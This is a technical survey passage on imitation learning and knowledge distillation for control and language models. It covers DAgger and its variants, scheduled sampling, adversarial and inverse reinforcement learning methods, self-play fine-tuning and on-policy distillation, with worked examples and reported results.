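The third task was reading handwritten words letter by letter, with the previous letter as a clue. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The gain is small, as one would expect when a mistake changes only one of the student's inputs.

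These results fit Foster and colleagues' theorem that recorded demonstrations are enough if the student can represent the teacher's policy. A linear controller almost certainly can't represent the policy of a human driver or of a planner that sees hidden information, and the flat learning curves suggest a shortage of data wasn't the problem.

DAgger also collects more labels than a single batch of demonstrations, which could account for its advantage. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) tests this with a simulated robot that has to retrieve an object from a pile. When trained on 26,373 teacher labels from states the student visited, the student succeeded in 87.8% of test scenes, 21.1 percentage points more than with the same number of labels from the teacher's own runs. Even with 111,555 labels from the teacher's runs, the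 student succeeded in only 78.8% of scenes. Most of DAgger's gain came in its first round, and later improvements were too small to distinguish clearly from zero.

### Computing the right move after a mistake

Researchers had already met the same problem in *structured prediction*, where a program's output consists of many linked decisions, as in tagging or parsing text. In some of these tasks, nobody has to ask a human what to do, because the gold output and the scoring rule together determine the best action even after an error.

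*Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) uses this approach in an algorithm called SEARN. Suppose a program tags each word in a sentence with its part of speech and is scored on the number of correct tags. If it gets the third word wrong, the best tag for the fourth is still the gold tag. For more complicated scoring rules, a search program can look for the best way to finish from the current state.

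SEARN begins with this gold-based teacher as its policy and gradually replaces it. At each state along a rollout, it tries every possible action, completes the output with the current policy, and computes the loss. It then subtracts the best action's loss from each action's loss and trains a classifier on the differences. Mistakes that add more loss therefore count more in training, whereas simple DAgger weights all disagreements with the teacher equally. At each decision, the new policy uses the new classifier with a small probability and the old policy otherwise.

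The proof requires the changes to be small. For an output with 100 decisions, the theorem uses a probability of one in a million and about nine million rounds. Daumé and colleagues call these values pessimistic and choose the probability with held-out data instead.

After a mistake, the best move can also be wrong by the gold standard. *A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing* (Goldberg and Nivre, 2012) shows this with the sentence "He wrote her a letter." A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on. Here "her" and "letter" should both attach to "wrote". The parser reads left to right, keeps unfinished words on a stack, and has four kinds of move. Conventional training used a *static oracle*, a program that converts the gold tree into one fixed sequence of correct moves.

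Suppose the parser puts "her" on the stack without attaching it to "wrote". It can't undo this, and "her" now blocks access to "wrote" until the parser removes it. If the parser then follows the static oracle, it misses the correct links for "her", "letter" and the final period, which makes three errors. Goldberg and Nivre's *dynamic oracle* instead attaches "her" to "letter", as in the phrase "her letter". This link is wrong, but the parser could no longer make the right one, and removing "her" lets it attach "letter" and the period to "wrote", so it makes one error.

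The dynamic oracle defines the cost of a move as the number of gold links that the move makes unreachable. Every move with zero cost counts as correct. For this parser, a program can find the cost by simple counting, so labeling any state the student reaches takes almost no computation.

From the third pass through the data, Goldberg and Nivre's training program followed the parser's own choice 90% of the time, even when it was wrong. On the standard English test set, the share of words with the right link and label rose from 87.7% to 88.7%. A version that accepted any move that kept the correct parse reachable, but never followed the parser's mistakes, reached only 87.8%, so nearly all of the gain came from training on the states those mistakes led to. Across ten languages the average gain was 1.5 points, although Hungarian and Turkish barely changed.

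Open-ended answers have no equivalent of counting links. The gold answer "Charles Darwin" doesn't determine how good every continuation of "Alfred" would be.

### Keeping the gold token after the prefix has changed

*Scheduled sampling* tries to expose a text model to its own mistakes without a teacher who can answer questions. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) describes a method in which the training program builds the prefix one position at a time, adding the gold token with probability κ and a token from the student otherwise. The probability κ starts near 1 and falls during training. The target at each position is still the original gold token.

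Scheduled sampling differs from DAgger in that it keeps the gold token as the target even after the student has sampled a different prefix. If the gold output is "Charles Darwin" and the student samples "Alfred", scheduled sampling trains it to write "Darwin" next. A teacher reading the same prefix could choose "Russel", as in Alfred Russel Wallace.

The method nevertheless worked well at first. On a set of photographs with human captions, scheduled sampling raised the BLEU score from 28.8 to 30.6, and Bengio and colleagues won a 2015 captioning competition with it. It also improved a parser's score from 86.5 to 88.1. Always using the student's own tokens lowered BLEU to 11.2, and flipping the coin once per caption instead of once per word was about as bad. Replacing gold words with random ones gave 29.2, still above the original 28.8, so some of the benefit did not come from exposure to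 the student's own mistakes. Scheduled sampling also makes training slower. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that each sampled token depends on the ones before it, so the program can no longer prepare every prefix in advance as it does in teacher forcing.

Huszár (2015) proves in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model* that scheduled sampling trains the student toward the wrong distribution. To see why, suppose half the gold outputs for a prompt are "Charles Darwin" and half are "Alfred Wallace". The student learns the first word correctly, producing "Charles" half the time and "Alfred" half the time.

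When the program replaces the first word with a sample, the sample has no connection to the gold output that supplies the second word. So after a sampled "Charles", the target is "Darwin" half the time and "Wallace" the other half. Mixing the two cases, the student with the lowest expected loss has

$$Q(\text{second} \mid \text{first}) = \kappa\, P(\text{second} \mid \text{first}) + (1 - \kappa)\, P(\text{second}),$$

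where $P$ describes the gold outputs. If κ is 0.5, the student writes "Darwin" after "Charles" with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A quarter of its outputs are therefore "Charles Wallace" or "Alfred Darwin", which never occur in the data. At κ = 0 it is half of them. A student that had learned the true pairs perfectly would have infinite loss at either setting, because it gives zero probability to targets that keep turning up.

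More data and a larger network don't help, since this is the minimum of the training objective. As κ falls to zero, the best student picks each word by its position and ignores the words before it, which is the only reason it recovers easily from a bad prefix.

The flaw is mildest when each input has one correct output. If the only gold output for a prompt is "Charles Darwin", then "Darwin" is the target whichever first word the student samples, and the best student still writes the right answer. Parsing is close to this situation, but image captioning is not, because the dataset has five different captions for each photograph. Huszár guesses that scheduled sampling won there because training stopped before it reached the bad optimum. *Professor Forcing* accepts the proof but takes the practical gains as a sign that teacher forcing needed some repair.

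### The price of asking

DAgger's labels are better than scheduled sampling's, but it needs a teacher throughout training. In DAgger's basic form, the teacher has to label every state of every rollout. Researchers usually relax this requirement when the teacher is human. *TILDE* (2026), a paper on training robots, describes the typical arrangement, in which a person watches the robot work and takes control only when it needs correcting. The recovery actions are then added to the training data. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) cites variants that limit the teacher's involvement further, including LazyDAgger, which tries to reduce how often control passes back and forth, and ThriftyDAgger, which works within a budget and reserves the teacher for novel or risky states.

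Human takeover also reduces the danger of letting a half-trained student drive. Falling off the track repeatedly does no harm in a kart-racing game, but similar mistakes in a real car could injure people. Giving the teacher a large share of control in early rounds also reduces this danger, though the states visited are then less like those the student would reach by itself.

The teacher's answers may also be bad. The theory treats the teacher's action as correct in every state, but the teacher has the least experience in the student's worst states. A language-model teacher may self-condition when it reads the student's errors. Sriraman and colleagues' noisy teacher gave random advice after a wrong total.

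*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) gives a reason not to apply DAgger directly to language-model agents (models that carry out a task over many steps with software tools). Many of an agent's actions prove right or wrong only later, when a tool returns a result or the task fails, so a teacher that must judge each step immediately will sometimes be wrong. The paper's method, SCoRe, filters out teacher errors automatically.

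A less demanding substitute is to add random disturbances during recording, which Zhang and colleagues studied. The robot carries out the teacher's action plus a small random push, but the recording keeps the action the teacher intended. The pushes affect only the states, so the labels show the teacher recovering, whereas the noisy teacher above had its mistakes recorded as labels.

They prove that pushes of a fixed size, equally strong in every direction, are enough for near-optimal imitation in their continuous control problems. The pushes don't have to explore every kind of state because they move the system in the directions in which a student's errors would grow, so the recoveries appear where the student needs them. DART, an older method, instead keeps adjusting the pushes to resemble the student's errors.

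Noise seems less likely to help with large mistakes. Small pushes would produce examples of a driver correcting a drift within the lane, but probably not of a driver recovering from a wrong turn.

### Corrections for language-model agents

Language-model agents make large mistakes of this kind. An agent that repairs software reads files, runs tests and edits code over dozens of turns. If it settles on the wrong file early, it works from then on in situations that the teacher's recordings don't cover. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how far cloned students strayed from their teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by comparing numerical summaries of the students' and teacher's histories. The gap dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then grew more slowly.

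Their remedy is to let the student begin and switch to the teacher at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one run, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the teacher then found it, fixed it and tested the fix. The training data include only runs whose final code passes the tests, and the student trains only on the teacher's turns. This method loses DAgger's guarantee, because after the teacher takes over, the states become less and less like those the student would reach. But the run reaches an end that a program can check, which a one-step correction doesn't.

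A 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Training it on 961 corrected runs plus 961 ordinary teacher runs raised the score to 39.0%, 23 more tasks than it solved when trained on about 2,000 ordinary runs. Adding more ordinary runs brought the score to 40.0%.

The details of the data mattered as much as the method. When the student also trained on its own turns from the successful runs, it scored 31.8%, hardly better than with no training. Filtering for runs that passed the tests wasn't enough either, because some passed despite long loops of reading the same files. Including those runs lowered the score by 3.6 points, even though they made up less than 4% of the data. With a 7-billion-parameter student, including them made the model worse than it was before training.

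*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. At every turn, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher is chosen less often as training proceeds. The teacher writes its own action at every turn, even when the student acts, and the student trains on the teacher's actions with log loss. Because the method needs only the teacher's text, the teacher can be a commercial model that doesn't reveal its token probabilities.

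The teacher was a Qwen coding model with 30 billion parameters, and the students had 4 and 8 billion. The table shows the percentage solved out of 466 problems from SWE-bench Verified.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Cloning the teacher's successful runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
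| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The turn-by-turn method did best at both student sizes, but its lead over on-policy distillation for the smaller student was only about 18 tasks. On a separate set of 100 held-out problems, the lead was one task. The comparison with reinforcement learning is not very informative, because GRPO trained on only 293 problems while the other methods had more than 2,300 available.

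The results during training are more informative. After about 3,000 examples, the 4-billion-parameter student had solved 20% of a 100-task subset with mixed control and 13% with on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues think a weak student acting alone soon gets lost, so the teacher ends up commenting on hopeless situations. They also measured reverse KL in the students' own states. Under cloning, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126, even as the student kept getting better at imitating the teacher's runs. With mixed control, it stayed near 0.10. This is fairly direct evidence that distribution shift occurs in a language model and that corrections reduce it.

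Other recent methods differ mainly in who continues after a correction. In SCoRe, the student continues alone. In *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), the student proposes each stretch of text, and the teacher accepts or corrects it before the run continues. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) uses finished runs of web-browsing agents. The teacher finds the first fatal step in a failed run and rewrites everything from there in the student's own style, using the web pages the student saw. This avoids running the task again, but the site might have shown different pages after the corrected step, and then the later targets would no longer fit their prefixes.

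## Inferring a reward or matching whole behavior instead of copying actions

Often no teacher is available to correct the student, but the student can still act by itself, and a program can compare the resulting behavior with the recorded demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation both build on this comparison.

### Many rewards fit the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the teacher's policy is optimal, then trains a student to maximize that reward. This is useful because a reward can apply in situations the demonstrations don't cover. For example, a reward for staying near the center of the lane still makes sense for a car that has drifted to the edge of the road.

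However, demonstrations don't determine the reward. A reward of zero for every outcome fits any demonstrations, because it makes all policies equally good. A teacher who answers "Charles Darwin" may care about accuracy, but a reward for naming any English naturalist fits that demonstration too. More data rule out some candidates, but no amount of data can distinguish a reward from the same reward doubled.

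This ambiguity matters less if the goal is only to do as well as the teacher. Joshi and colleagues consider an artificial reward of 1 for any answer the teacher might give and 0 for everything else. They prove that if the teacher is optimal, a student that scores well under this reward also does well under the true one, whatever it is. The ambiguity matters more when someone wants to use the reward for a new task.

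A common way to choose among rewards is to add a bonus for randomness. In the version that Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, build on, the chosen reward $r$ solves

$$\max_r \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\text{teacher}}[r] - \max_\pi \big( \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + H(\pi) \big) \Big),$$

where the expectations are of total reward and $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy's choices. The search favors rewards that put the teacher as far ahead as possible of the best alternative policy. Zero reward no longer works, because the best policy under it would act completely at random. The inner maximization is a full reinforcement learning problem, though, and older methods solved it again for every candidate reward.

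### Matching how often each situation occurs

Ho and Ermon avoid that repeated work by using the *occupancy* of a policy, which measures how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The discount γ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight. Occupancy can differ between students with the same error rate on recorded states. In the earlier 1,200-step drive, two students had equal error rates, but the one that couldn't recover spent about 42% of its time off course, while the one that took ten steps on average to recover spent about 1%.

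Each possible occupancy belongs to exactly one policy. Ho and Ermon prove that if any reward is allowed, inferring a reward and then maximizing it produces a policy with exactly the teacher's occupancy. The reward then serves only to match the teacher's behavior, so a program can try to match that behavior directly.

With few demonstrations, an exact match would be a mistake, because the student would have to avoid every state and action missing from the recordings. Ho and Ermon instead train a classifier, the *discriminator*, to estimate how far apart the two occupancies are. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), repeats three steps:

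1. The student acts in the environment, and the program records its state–action pairs.
2. The discriminator $D$ trains to output a number near 1 for the student's pairs and near 0 for the teacher's.
3. The student takes a small reinforcement learning step to reduce its total expected cost, where each pair costs $\log D(s,a)$.

The best possible discriminator outputs the student's share of the combined visits to a pair. If the student visits a pair nine times as often as the teacher, $D$ is 0.9 and the cost is −0.11. If it visits a ninth as often, $D$ is 0.1 and the cost is −2.30. The student therefore lowers its cost by moving toward situations where the teacher spends more time. Because it minimizes the total cost over the rollout, it also learns to avoid actions that lead to unfamiliar states many steps later.

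When the occupancies match, the discriminator $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, so it no longer contains a useful reward. For this reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not count GAIL as fully inverse reinforcement learning.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using small sets of demonstrations, each with about 50 state–action pairs. On their scale, a random policy scores 0% and the teacher scores 100%. GAIL reached at least 70% on most of the harder tasks with almost every dataset size. When a simulated humanoid had to learn to walk, behavior cloning never exceeded 60%, while GAIL matched the teacher with every dataset size they tried. Behavior cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, a task with a simple robot arm.

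The comparison somewhat disadvantages behavior cloning, which trained on only 70% of each dataset and used the rest to decide when to stop. GAIL also needed a lot of interaction with the environment, about as many steps as it took to train the original teacher from the true reward. Because it needs fewer demonstrations but more interaction, it is better suited to a simulator than to a real road.

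### Inverse reinforcement learning for language models

For text, adding a token to a prefix makes a longer prefix, so the occupancy of a prefix is its probability multiplied by a discount for its length. Matching occupancies exactly therefore means matching the distribution of outputs, which maximum likelihood already targets. Occupancy matching and maximum likelihood differ only when the student can't match that distribution perfectly.

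Wulfmeier and colleagues derive their objective, log loss plus an extra term, from IQLearn, a method that replaces GAIL's contest between two networks with a single training objective. Averaged over the demonstrations, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{teacher}}\Big[ -\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \big( v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\, v(s') \big)^2 \Big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next prefix, λ sets the strength of the extra term, and $v(s)$ estimates the value of a prefix. The network computes $v$ as the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its raw token scores, so it needs no new parts. Adding the same number to every raw score leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training does not constrain the overall level of the scores. The extra term uses that level to link each token to what comes after it.

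Suppose γ is 1, a prefix has value 2, and the gold token has probability 0.5, whose log is about −0.69. If the next prefix has value 1.5, the squared penalty is (2 − 0.69 − 1.5)², or about 0.04. If the next prefix has value 0, the penalty is about 1.7. Training can reduce the penalty by changing either the token's probability or the two values, so information from later tokens can affect earlier ones.

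The researchers fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on news summaries and grade-school mathematics, and a PaLM2 model on mathematics, summaries of Reddit posts and English-to-German translation. IQLearn improved task scores slightly. Apart from some failed runs, all the T5 scores for news summaries, across methods and two model sizes, were within about three points on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. IQLearn improved diversity more, producing outputs that resembled each other less at a similar level of quality. With prolonged training on the smallest sets of news summaries, models trained with maximum likelihood got worse, but those trained with IQLearn did not.

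These main results used no rollouts, so the method needed fairly little extra computation. An update took 196 milliseconds for the smallest T5 model, compared with 189 under maximum likelihood, and 1,355 milliseconds for the largest, compared with 1,031. Generating a batch of the largest model's own outputs would have added about 1,800 milliseconds. Adding rollouts on mathematics barely changed accuracy but improved diversity considerably.

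The quantity inside the squared term works as an inferred reward for each token, and rollouts also helped make this reward meaningful. When training included some of the student's own outputs, an output's total reward had a rank correlation of 0.64 with ROUGE-1 on Reddit summaries, 0.43 with BLEU on translation and 0.17 with accuracy on mathematics. For models trained by maximum likelihood, the correlations were all between −0.05 and 0.04. The weak correlation on mathematics is understandable, since only the final number determines correctness.

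GAIL was much harder to use on text. It needed a student already trained by maximum likelihood, and even then Wulfmeier and colleagues struggled to stabilize it on PaLM2. One difficulty is that a language model's own output determines when its answer ends. The student can therefore raise its total reward by ending immediately when the discriminator's rewards are negative, or by writing to the length limit when they are positive.

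### A backspace key

A language model normally can't return to a good prefix after writing a bad token. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) adds an action that deletes the last token. A model that writes "Alfred" can then delete it and write "Charles", much as a car can steer back into its lane.

Cundy and Ermon use a method based on IQLearn to match the student's occupancies to those of the data, with a divergence that penalizes sequences outside the data more heavily than forward KL does. The student trains on its own recent outputs as well as on gold outputs. Gold outputs contain no deletions, so the training program occasionally inserts a random token into one, followed by a backspace.

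Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 5,000 arithmetic questions in various number bases. SequenceMatch gave more correct answers than either maximum likelihood or behavior cloning with the same inserted errors. Without inserted errors, the improvement was small because the model had no examples of how to use the new backspace key. When they started the model's answers with wrong digits, it deleted them in all four printed examples, though it didn't always reach the correct answer.

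On ordinary web text, SequenceMatch scored 0.91 on MAUVE, a measure of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human text, while maximum likelihood scored 0.85. Maximum likelihood with a backspace key scored 0.84, so the key was not enough without the new objective. SequenceMatch predicted held-out text slightly less well, with a perplexity (the exponential of average log loss) of 7.13 instead of 6.99, as expected when optimizing something other than log loss.

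### Learning to prefer gold outputs to one's own

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, also starts from a model that has already trained on gold outputs. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, have the current model $p_t$ write its own response $y'$ to each prompt. A copy of the model, $p_\theta$, then trains to make the gold output $y$ more probable relative to $y'$:

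$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \ell\left( \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_t(y' \mid x)} \right) \right], \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$$

At the start the copy is identical to the current model, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With λ = 1, doubling the probability of the gold output and halving that of the current model's response lowers the loss to 0.22. The trained copy then becomes the current model and writes new responses, and the process repeats. It stops when the model's distribution equals that of the gold outputs, because the two can no longer be distinguished. Chen and colleagues prove that this is the only stopping point for a suitable λ, provided the model can represent the gold distribution.

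The SPIN paper applies the method to a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, using 50,000 prompts from the model's earlier fine-tuning data. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. In a separate comparison, two more passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset of 200,000 dialogues raised the average by less than a point. The paper presents SPIN as a better use of human demonstrations, but an OpenAI model generated these dialogues.

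### Whether rollouts add anything

SPIN has the same ideal student as maximum likelihood and uses the same gold outputs. The rest of its training data is the student's own text, which contains no new information about the teacher. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) states this objection using the *data processing inequality*, a theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. A reward model can lose information from the demonstrations but can't add any, and sampling from the student can't add any either.

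They prove a striking version of this for SPIN with a linear loss in place of ℓ. The responses written by the current student then contribute nothing to the average update, because

$$\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x) = \sum_{y'} \nabla \pi(y' \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so lowering each output's probability in proportion to how often the student writes it changes nothing on average. The remaining update is the same as in supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues used the curved loss ℓ and generated responses only once per round, so their update matches supervised fine-tuning only at the start of a round, up to a constant factor. After that, pairs that the student already separates well count for less. SPIN uses no extra information, so any lasting advantage must come from that reweighting or from the practical details of training.

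One reply is that rollouts reveal the environment's dynamics. Taking a wrong turn shows where the car goes next, which the demonstrations don't. This adds information about the environment, though not about the teacher, and GAIL depends on it. *TAD* (2026) applies an adversarial reward to robot control, a similar setting in which the student's actions change its future observations.

The reply is weak for ordinary text, where the program already includes the rule that each token extends the prefix. Wulfmeier and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small navigation task. When the student could return after a wrong move, training with rollouts gave a success rate more than 11% higher than training on demonstrations alone. When the student couldn't return, which is also the case when generating text without a backspace, the difference was within the margin of error.

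Another reply is that a reward may be easier to learn than a policy. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze, where a reward only has to favor paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to give the right direction at every junction. A learner that finds a simple reward first then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas maximum likelihood searches all the policies the network can represent. The data processing inequality still holds, but the reward learner can make better use of the same data because it searches fewer policies. Joshi and colleagues' theorem relies on the same idea, showing that a simple rule for correct answers is learnable even when maximum likelihood fails.

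### Testing the simple-reward explanation

Swamy and colleagues tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts. Their data were pairs of summaries with a label for the preferred one, not demonstrations, so the results bear only indirectly on imitation. One student trained directly on the pairs. A second student wrote 25 summaries per prompt, had them ranked by a reward model trained on the same pairs, and trained on the best and worst. Both used the same optimizer, starting model and number of updates. GPT-4o preferred the second student's summaries to reference summaries more often than it did the first's, by about 10 to 12 percentage points.

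The experiments gave little support to several other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, though it should have helped if extra samples simply made the optimization easier. The advantage persisted when all the preference data came from a single model, so it didn't depend on training the reward model on varied text. A reward model much smaller than the student selected summaries about as well as a full-sized one, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

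The researchers then tested two settings where judging a summary was about as hard as writing one. With two-word summaries, rollouts improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. When summaries were scored by word overlap with a hidden reference summary, rollouts gave no improvement, as the hypothesis predicts.

Neither test is decisive. Two-word summaries leave almost no room for compounding errors, so the gap could also have closed because there were fewer of these errors. In the other test, a reward model can't determine the hidden reference for a new prompt, and an inaccurate reward would be useless under almost any theory. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will disappear with enough data, but it stayed roughly constant at every dataset size Swamy and colleagues tried. They reply that the available data may be far from enough. Their explanation of when rollouts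 help is the best supported of those they consider, but it remains a hypothesis.

### Learning to reason from answers alone

More direct evidence comes from demonstrations that contain a final answer but no working. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train one language model in two roles, student and critic. The student writes out its reasoning and an answer. The critic sees that answer and the gold one, unlabeled, and either picks the one it judges to be gold or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for picking correctly and the student for fooling it, with a partial reward for ties.

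An earlier version gave the critic one answer at a time. As the student improved, the critic's verdicts became little better than chance and training became unstable. Comparing answers in pairs, allowing ties and reusing old answers to train the critic made the process more stable.

The method beat others that also lacked an answer checker, including supervised fine-tuning and repeated rounds of preference training that favored gold answers over the student's own. It led by 13.7 percentage points on a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, and by 8.2 on harder mathematics. On poetry, its win rate against the gold poems, as judged by GPT-5, was 19.1 points higher. On the number puzzle, it nearly matched reinforcement learning with a real checker.

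The puzzle fits the simple-reward explanation well, since checking a sum is much easier than finding it. The harder mathematics may fit too, because the critic is given the gold answer. Checking an answer without it can require solving the problem, but comparing the two answers is much easier.

Adversarial training can also imitate a commercial model when only its text output is available. Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that this approach consistently beat fine-tuning the student on the teacher's responses. Their method still begins with an epoch of ordinary fine-tuning, as noted in *SODA* (2026). *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds persistent comparisons to keep the learned reward stable as the student changes.

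A discriminator may also learn to recognize the teacher's style instead of sound reasoning if every teacher output counts as good and every student output as bad. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore counts the student's reasoning as good when its answer agrees with the teacher's, and uses copies of the teacher's reasoning with deliberate errors as additional bad examples. Style then no longer separates the two groups, although faulty student reasoning that reaches the teacher's answer still counts as good.

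## Ways a student model can learn from a teacher model

A student model can learn from a teacher language model's answers or from its next-token probabilities. Researchers call training on either one *distillation*. The teacher can answer the same prompt as many times as the developer can afford, and its next-token probabilities are available for any prefix, including one the student wrote. A person can demonstrate a task only so many times and can't state the probability of every word they might have written next.

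Scoring a text is much faster than writing it. A teacher needs 1,000 steps in a row to write 1,000 tokens, but it can compute its probabilities for 1,000 existing tokens in a single pass. Some commercial models, though, return only text, not probabilities.

### Training on the teacher's text

The simplest method treats the teacher's outputs as gold outputs. With $q$ for the teacher and $\pi$ for the student, the loss is

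$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = -\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced this loss to compress translation networks. The loss sums over every possible translation, so Kim and Rush replaced the sum with a single output from *beam search*, which extends several promising partial translations at once and returns the most probable one it finds. They then trained the student on this output with ordinary log loss. The method worked well, even though for German and English the simplest version of the search returned translations with only 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average.

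Sampling from the teacher instead gives an unbiased estimate of the sum, but it also changes what an ideal student learns. If the teacher answers "Charles Darwin" 60% of the time and "Darwin" 40%, a student trained on samples learns that split, while one trained on the teacher's most probable output learns to write "Charles Darwin" every time.

If the dataset also has gold translations, the student could train on both those and the teacher's translations, but the two often differ a lot, so the student would be learning two different outputs for the same sentence. Kim and Rush instead kept the teacher's 35 best candidates for each sentence and trained the student on the one closest to the gold translation.

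*Rejection sampling* adds a correctness check. The loss stays the same, but the outputs now come from

$$q_{\text{correct}}(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]}{P(\text{teacher is correct} \mid x)},$$

where the symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For chemistry questions, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, sampled up to eight responses per question from GPT-4o and kept one with the right final answer. They obtained a usable demonstration for every question. With harder questions, filtering also changes which prompts are in the dataset. Eight attempts produce at least one correct answer 83% of the time if the teacher's success rate is 20%, but only 15% of the time if it is 2%.

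### Training on the teacher's probabilities

A sampled token is a *hard label*. The teacher's whole next-token distribution is a *soft label*, and training on soft labels minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<h}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<h})\big)\right].$$

A hard label for the first token of the *Origin of Species* answer is either "Charles" or "Darwin", while the soft label contains the 60–40 split between them. Both kinds of label produce the same average update, by the earlier identity for log loss, so soft labels reduce training noise without changing the target.

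It is odd, then, that adding hard labels back can help. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, trained students on a weighted sum of the two losses,

$$\lambda\, \ell_{\text{soft}} + (1 - \lambda)\, \ell_{\text{hard}},$$

and found that it consistently beat soft labels alone. The mixture made the student a worse match for the teacher on the teacher's own prefixes. But its disagreement with the teacher grew less when it moved to prefixes it had written itself, and this more than made up for the difference. Wang and colleagues define exposure bias as exactly that growth in disagreement.

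They explain the result by dividing prefixes into two kinds. At a "bridge", such as the choice between plus and minus in a calculation, one wrong token can ruin everything after it. At a "garden", such as the choice between "excellent" and "great", several tokens are acceptable. In theory, one can tell them apart by forcing a particular token at a single prefix, letting the teacher write the rest, and measuring how much more the student then disagrees with the teacher. Hard labels concentrate the student's probability on one token, which is safer at bridges, while soft labels preserve variety at gardens.

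This explanation holds only if the hard label is correct. For example, if the correct sign is plus, the teacher might give plus a probability of 0.9 and minus 0.1. When the recorded label and the teacher's probabilities have equal weight, the student's best probability for minus is 0.05 if the recorded sign is plus. But a tenth of the samples contain a minus, and for those the best probability for minus is 0.55. The average is still 0.1, so sampled hard labels don't make bridges safer by themselves. They could if a correctness check removed the bad samples, or if limited data and a small network made the student favor the teacher's most common choices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two losses are equivalent with unlimited data and that the difference comes from training under realistic limits. The improvement is well supported, but the reason for it is less certain.

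### On-policy distillation as an algorithm

The methods so far train on prefixes from the teacher or from a dataset. On-policy distillation uses the student's prefixes. In the version that Thinking Machines describes, each round has four steps:

1. The student writes an output for a prompt, and the program records the log-probability of each token.
2. The teacher processes the finished output and computes its own log-probability for each of the same tokens.
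3. The program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's to give each token a score.
4. The program updates the student's weights, raising the probability of tokens with high scores and lowering that of tokens with low ones.

In symbols, the score and the update direction are

$$A_h = \log q(y_h \mid x, y_{<h}) - \log \pi(y_h \mid x, y_{<h}), \qquad \sum_{h=1}^{H} A_h\, \nabla \log \pi(y_h \mid x, y_{<h}).$$

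Suppose the student answers "Alfred Russel Wallace":

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alfred" | 0.10 | 0.001 | −4.61 |
| "Russel" | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.47 |
| "Wallace" | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.10 |
| End of sequence | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

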